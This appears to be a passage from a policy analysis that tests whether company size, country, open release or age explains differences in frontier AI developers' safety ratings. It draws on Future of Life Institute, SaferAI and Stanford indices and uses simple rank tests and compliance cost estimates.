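Raters would need to list every company that qualifies before anyone looks at the companies' safety records. One possible basis is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which captured all the frontier models of July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The threshold would exclude Writer, whose model used about an eighth of that computing power, and this seems right for a study of severe risks.

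The main difficulty is that many companies don't publish their training compute. Raters could estimate it, or add any company whose model is no more than a year behind the leaders on tests of hacking and biology. Unlike a list of published frameworks, both approaches would include companies that have published nothing about safety.

If the list had only a few dozen companies, it would be best to score them all. Otherwise, raters could group the companies by size and country and choose some at random from each group. They would need far more than three smaller developers, including several from the United States.

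Raters would also have to score companies that refuse to cooperate. Wan and colleagues did this for six companies, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't do it for Cohere or Microsoft. For Chinese companies, this would mean searching Chinese-language documents as thoroughly as English ones. Raters should record missing evidence separately from evidence of bad practice, so readers can see how much an average depends on missing evidence.

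A full survey of this kind would be expensive, but the Future of Life Institute could improve its index at little cost by adding Moonshot, Magic and Cohere. Moonshot has models close to the frontier. SaferAI, whose evidence the institute already uses, has analyzed the frameworks of Magic and Cohere.

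## Separating size from country, openness and age

The three smaller developers in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index came fifth, eighth and ninth out of nine. These ranks may not be due to size alone, because none of the three is American, all release open weights, and two, DeepSeek and Mistral, started only in 2023. Nine companies are too few to separate these factors with the usual statistical methods. It is still possible to calculate how unusual the ranking is, and to compare companies that differ in size but share a country or a release policy.

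### How unusual the ranking is

If size had nothing to do with rank, three companies would rank as low as the smaller developers 4.8% of the time, according to an exact rank test. The smaller developers' ranks add up to 22 (5 + 8 + 9), and only four of the 84 ways to pick three ranks out of nine add up to 22 or more: 7-8-9, 6-8-9, 6-7-9 and 5-8-9.

This is just under the 5% cutoff that many researchers use, but it depends on which companies are compared. Counting xAI as a smaller developer lowers it to 1.6%. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic, so that the smaller developers are compared only with conglomerates, raises it to 11.4%.

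Grouping the companies by ownership removes the pattern completely. The five stand-alone companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have an average rank of 5, and so do the four conglomerate developers. Having a corporate parent therefore gives no visible advantage. Several other groupings fit the ranking better than size does:

| Group | Ranks | Sets of ranks as low or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone companies | 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 | 69 of 126 (54.8%) |
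| Smaller developers | 5, 8, 9 | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |
| Companies without an American owner or base | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4 of 126 (3.2%) |
| Companies founded in 2023 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 of 84 (1.2%) |
| Companies that did not answer the survey | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 of 126 (0.8%) |

These percentages describe nine companies on one date and can't show what caused their grades. Company size was not randomly assigned, and the institute did not choose the companies at random. The five groups also overlap, and DeepSeek and Mistral belong to all of them. Anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one with a very low percentage.

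Age alone doesn't seem to explain the differences in safety. The three companies founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom three places, but Anthropic published a safety framework when it was about two and a half years old, while Mistral still had none at three. Cohere, founded in 2019, is older than Anthropic, yet SaferAI gave Cohere's framework less than a quarter of Anthropic's score.

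SaferAI's ratings allow a second test with different smaller developers. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, Magic came tenth and Cohere last. Only two of the 66 possible pairs of ranks (3.0%) are that low or lower.

This result can change from striking to unremarkable depending on how G42 and Naver are classified, which is debatable. Counting G42, in third place, as a smaller developer raises the figure to 18.6% (or 18.2% if companies with equal scores share a rank). Counting Naver instead lowers it to 0.5%.

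The two tests agree even though they have no smaller developer in common, which makes a real gap more likely. But they are not fully independent, because they share some indicators and many large companies.

### Companies in the same country

The five American companies in the institute's index, counting Google DeepMind with its parent Alphabet, average 1.78, while the other four average 0.64. None of the five is a smaller developer, so a difference due to country could easily be mistaken for one due to size.

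China is the only country with both large and smaller developers in the index. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, Z.ai 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. Alibaba Cloud leads the average of the two smaller developers by about 0.2, less than a third of the 0.65 gap between large and smaller developers in the whole index. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute put both smaller companies slightly ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's far greater resources have made little difference to its grades. In the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gave all three Chinese companies the same three recommendations, word for word.

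These Chinese companies resemble each other partly because of China's laws, which already require security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover. A company with these duties has less reason to write voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute warned in its Summer 2025 AI Safety Index that it was scoring companies on norms, such as self-governance, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

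This is only a partial excuse. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the severe risks of frontier AI, so a company could obey every national rule without testing for those risks. The excuse also doesn't apply to Mistral, which has no larger European rival in the index for comparison.

Country explains much less of the gap in SaferAI's scores. Magic scores 11%, the lowest of the nine American companies, while the five American conglomerates average 18.6%. Cohere scores lowest of the three non-American companies, behind G42 and Naver. If size made no difference, the chance of a smaller developer coming last in both groups would be one in 27. California's revenue threshold can't explain Magic's score either, because all twelve companies had published frameworks before the state's law took effect.

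Holding country fixed removes most of the evidence for a size effect in the institute's index but hardly changes the evidence in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI's result is weak evidence for a general rule, though, because Magic is the only smaller American developer in either set of ratings.

### Open and closed releases

The institute's index includes no closed smaller developer, so it can't separate size from openness. Stanford's transparency index has open and closed companies in both size classes. The table below averages their overall scores and their scores on the 22 points for safety disclosure. A company counts as open or closed based on how it released the flagship model that the index scored.

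| Class and release | Companies | Overall, out of 100 | Safety, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate, open | IBM, Meta, Alibaba Cloud | 50.7 | 10.0 |
| Conglomerate, closed | Google, Amazon | 40.0 | 12.5 |
| Smaller, open | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek | 49.0 | 9.0 |
| Smaller, closed | Writer, Mistral, Midjourney | 34.7 | 8.3 |

Among both smaller developers and conglomerates, companies with open models disclose more overall, as Stanford CRFM found across all 13 companies. They do not clearly disclose more or less about safety. Smaller developers trail conglomerates on safety by 1.0 point among companies with open models and by 4.2 points among those with closed models, so open release does not account for the gap.

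Each row has only two or three companies, and a single company can change the answer. Without IBM, the open conglomerates average 4.5 points for safety, half the average of the open smaller developers.

Country matters less here than in the institute's index. Stanford CRFM reports that American companies score higher on average, mainly because they disclose more about what happens after release. Among the smaller developers, the two American companies average 8.5 safety points and the three others average 8.7.

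Releasing a model's weights openly lets others remove some safeguards, but a company can still test the model for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model.

### Whether weaker models need fewer precautions

A company whose models trail the leaders' may have less to guard against. Anthropic (2023) built its first framework on this idea. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials:

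- ASL-1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as one that only plays chess.
- ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful, for example because a search engine offers the same information. Anthropic put its own models here.
- ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. These need much stronger security and testing.

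Under a system like this, a developer with an ASL-2 model isn't lagging if it lacks ASL-3 safeguards, so a scorecard that holds every company to the same standard would mark it down unfairly.

For its first index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It dropped the idea for simplicity and noted that the ranking would have been the same. If the three smaller developers got that bonus today, their average would rise from 0.56 to 0.89, halving their distance from the conglomerates. They would rank fifth, seventh and eighth, and a combined ranking this low or lower would occur by chance 13% of the time.

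But a developer has to test its model to know how few precautions the model needs. The institute found no such tests from any of the three developers, so they can't justify taking fewer precautions by saying their models are harmless.

Anthropic wrote its framework in 2023 for models far weaker than the ones Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral now release without a framework. Comparing the companies at the same level of capability, rather than on the same date, therefore makes the smaller developers look worse, not better. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, so it is far too capable for weakness to excuse the lack of a framework.

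Weak models are a better excuse for skipping the most expensive precautions, such as controlled trials with human volunteers or security that could withstand a foreign intelligence agency. A company with weak models could publish a short policy that says which test results would make it take further precautions.

### Anthropic with 160 employees

When Anthropic wrote its framework, it was even smaller than the earlier figure of under a thousand employees suggests. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, reported in July that the company had 160 employees. Anthropic published the framework on September 19, so it probably still had fewer than 300.

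Anthropic's caution also affected its releases. According to Roose, the company built a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it because employees feared misuse. It then took months to release Claude 2, partly because its testers kept finding new ways the model could be dangerous.

Anthropic was an unusual small company, though. It had raised more than $1 billion, or over $6 million per employee, and its founders included people who had led safety and policy at OpenAI. It also had help from ARC Evals (now METR), which had developed the general approach and advised on tests of whether models can act autonomously.

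Smaller developers today could copy some of this. METR still helps companies write frameworks, and Mistral's latest funding round was far larger than $1 billion. But a company can't easily acquire founders who believe the risks are serious, as Anthropic's did. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, describes a "mission-obsessed culture" that grew out of those founders' view that OpenAI was too relaxed about safety.

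Anthropic had about 2,000 employees, by Olson's headcount, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. It had made that promise in its first framework, when it had a few hundred employees at most. Growth clearly did not prevent the change, though it may not have caused it either, since competition also intensified in those years.

### Four editions of the index

If growth improves safety practices, companies' scores should rise as they get bigger. The Future of Life Institute has now published four editions of its index:

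| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
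| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Small changes in score between editions mean little because the institute keeps adjusting the index. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the panel of reviewers changed each time. The two most recent editions are the easiest to compare, since the latest kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added one on safety incidents and one on military work.

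In the first edition, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) came fourth of six, ahead of xAI and Meta and not far behind OpenAI. Anthropic, which had about 940 employees at the time, came first. That edition gave little reason to think that small companies were worse.

Z.ai has fallen further behind the large companies since the index's first edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta averaged 1.41 in that edition and 2.07 in the latest, while Z.ai's score fell from 1.11 to 0.88. The gap grew from 0.3 points to 1.2, though changes to the index may account for some of the increase.

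Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta's rise in rank exaggerates its progress. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in Winter 2025, and Meta would have come fourth in Summer 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of the companies just ahead of it fell.

Meta's grades rose in four of the six domains, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Meta was already one of the largest companies when it came last in 2024, so growth does not explain these improvements.

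xAI's fall is more informative because its score nearly halved. Its grades dropped in every domain where it did not already have an F. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. SpaceX's takeover came only four months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, too soon to judge SpaceX as an owner, but access to more money did not quickly improve xAI's grades.

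Some of the change in scores reflects who answered the survey. xAI answered it in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026, and Meta did the reverse. The information-sharing domain, where answering the survey directly affects the score, accounts for about 0.1 of Meta's 0.22-point gain and 0.17 of xAI's 0.52-point loss. The survey could also have affected other domains, such as governance, but it is unlikely to explain all of xAI's fall.

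DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, and the company had no safety framework at any point. In Winter 2025, the institute credited it with contributing to standards and with employees who spoke more openly about severe risks. Even so, swings of more than half a point suggest that reviewers have trouble grading a company that publishes so little. These swings are nearly as large as the gap between smaller developers and conglomerates.

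The rank test's results also vary over time. In Winter 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek came fifth and seventh of eight. A random ordering would rank them at least this low overall 21.4% of the time, or 28.6% if xAI, then still a startup, is added to the group. The stronger pattern in Summer 2026 depends heavily on Mistral, which joined the index in last place. Without Mistral, the figure would be 14.3% instead of 4.8%.

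### What safety staff cost

The best reason to expect small companies to lag is that much safety work takes about as much effort at a small company as at a large one. Testing one model for dangerous abilities, for example, takes up a larger share of the staff at a developer with 50 employees than at one with 50,000.

Good figures on these costs are rare. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers, estimated what it would take for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, including internal and external safety evaluations. It assumed five people working full-time for three months on each model. A company that released four models a year would therefore need all five people year-round.

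| Company | Share of staff needed |
|---|---|
| Startup with 25 employees | 20% |
| Anthropic in July 2023 (160) | 3% |
| Anthropic in September 2026 (5,300) | 0.1% |

Assuming each person costs $400,000 a year, the work would cost about $500,000 per model. That is a significant expense for Writer, at 6% to 7% of what it spent on its flagship model, but less than 0.02% of Mistral's €3 billion funding round.

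*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher estimates of the cost of complying with the final AI Act, of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. Neither estimate is specific to frontier safety. A fixed cost of €400,000 would reach 17% of development costs only if the project cost about €2.4 million or less, which is far too little to train a frontier model.

Testing a 2026 model properly is surely more expensive than the 2023 memo assumed, because evaluators now have to check whether models can attack whole computer networks. If it took ten times as much work, a 25-person startup couldn't do it alone, but it would still cost Mistral less than 0.2% of one funding round.

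Fixed costs are therefore a real obstacle for the smallest companies but a weak excuse for the three in the institute's index. Z.ai says its safety team is at least twice the size the memo assumed, yet the company published no tests for dangerous capabilities. Cost also poorly predicts where smaller developers fall behind, since they trail conglomerates by about as much on safety frameworks, which are cheap to write, as on risk assessment, which is expensive.

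### Testing the three explanations

The table compares the predictions of the three possible explanations (lateness, a difference in kind, and no effect of size) with the evidence.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Scores rise as a company grows | Failed for Z.ai and xAI |
| Late | Missing frameworks appear within a year or two | Failed for Mistral and Z.ai |
| Different in kind | New money changes little | Too early to tell for Mistral |
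| Different in kind | Gaps cluster in practices that require hosting the model | Failed |
| No effect of size | Companies that differ only in size score alike | Roughly held in China, failed in the United States |

A late start is the weakest explanation for the differences in safety, although Magic partly fits it. METR lists Magic, along with the leading companies, among the nine whose frameworks set capability thresholds. Nvidia and Naver, both much larger, are not on that list. Magic's framework still lacks details, which the company may add as it grows.

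Releasing open-weight models, as Mistral does, doesn't explain smaller developers' largest safety gaps, because those gaps are in work that a company can do just as well for an open-weight model. A simpler and better explanation is that the people running some companies don't think severe risks deserve much attention. Mistral's leaders play those risks down in public, and Cohere rejects several of them outright in its framework. But this is a difference in beliefs rather than size, since Anthropic's founders held the opposite beliefs when their company was small.

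The strongest evidence that size has no effect comes from the institute's index, where the gap between smaller and larger developers nearly disappears among Chinese companies. In the United States, the only evidence that size matters is Magic's framework, which scored 11%, compared with 16% for the weakest framework from an American conglomerate. Rating a few more American startups, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, would do more to settle the question than any further analysis of the existing ranks.
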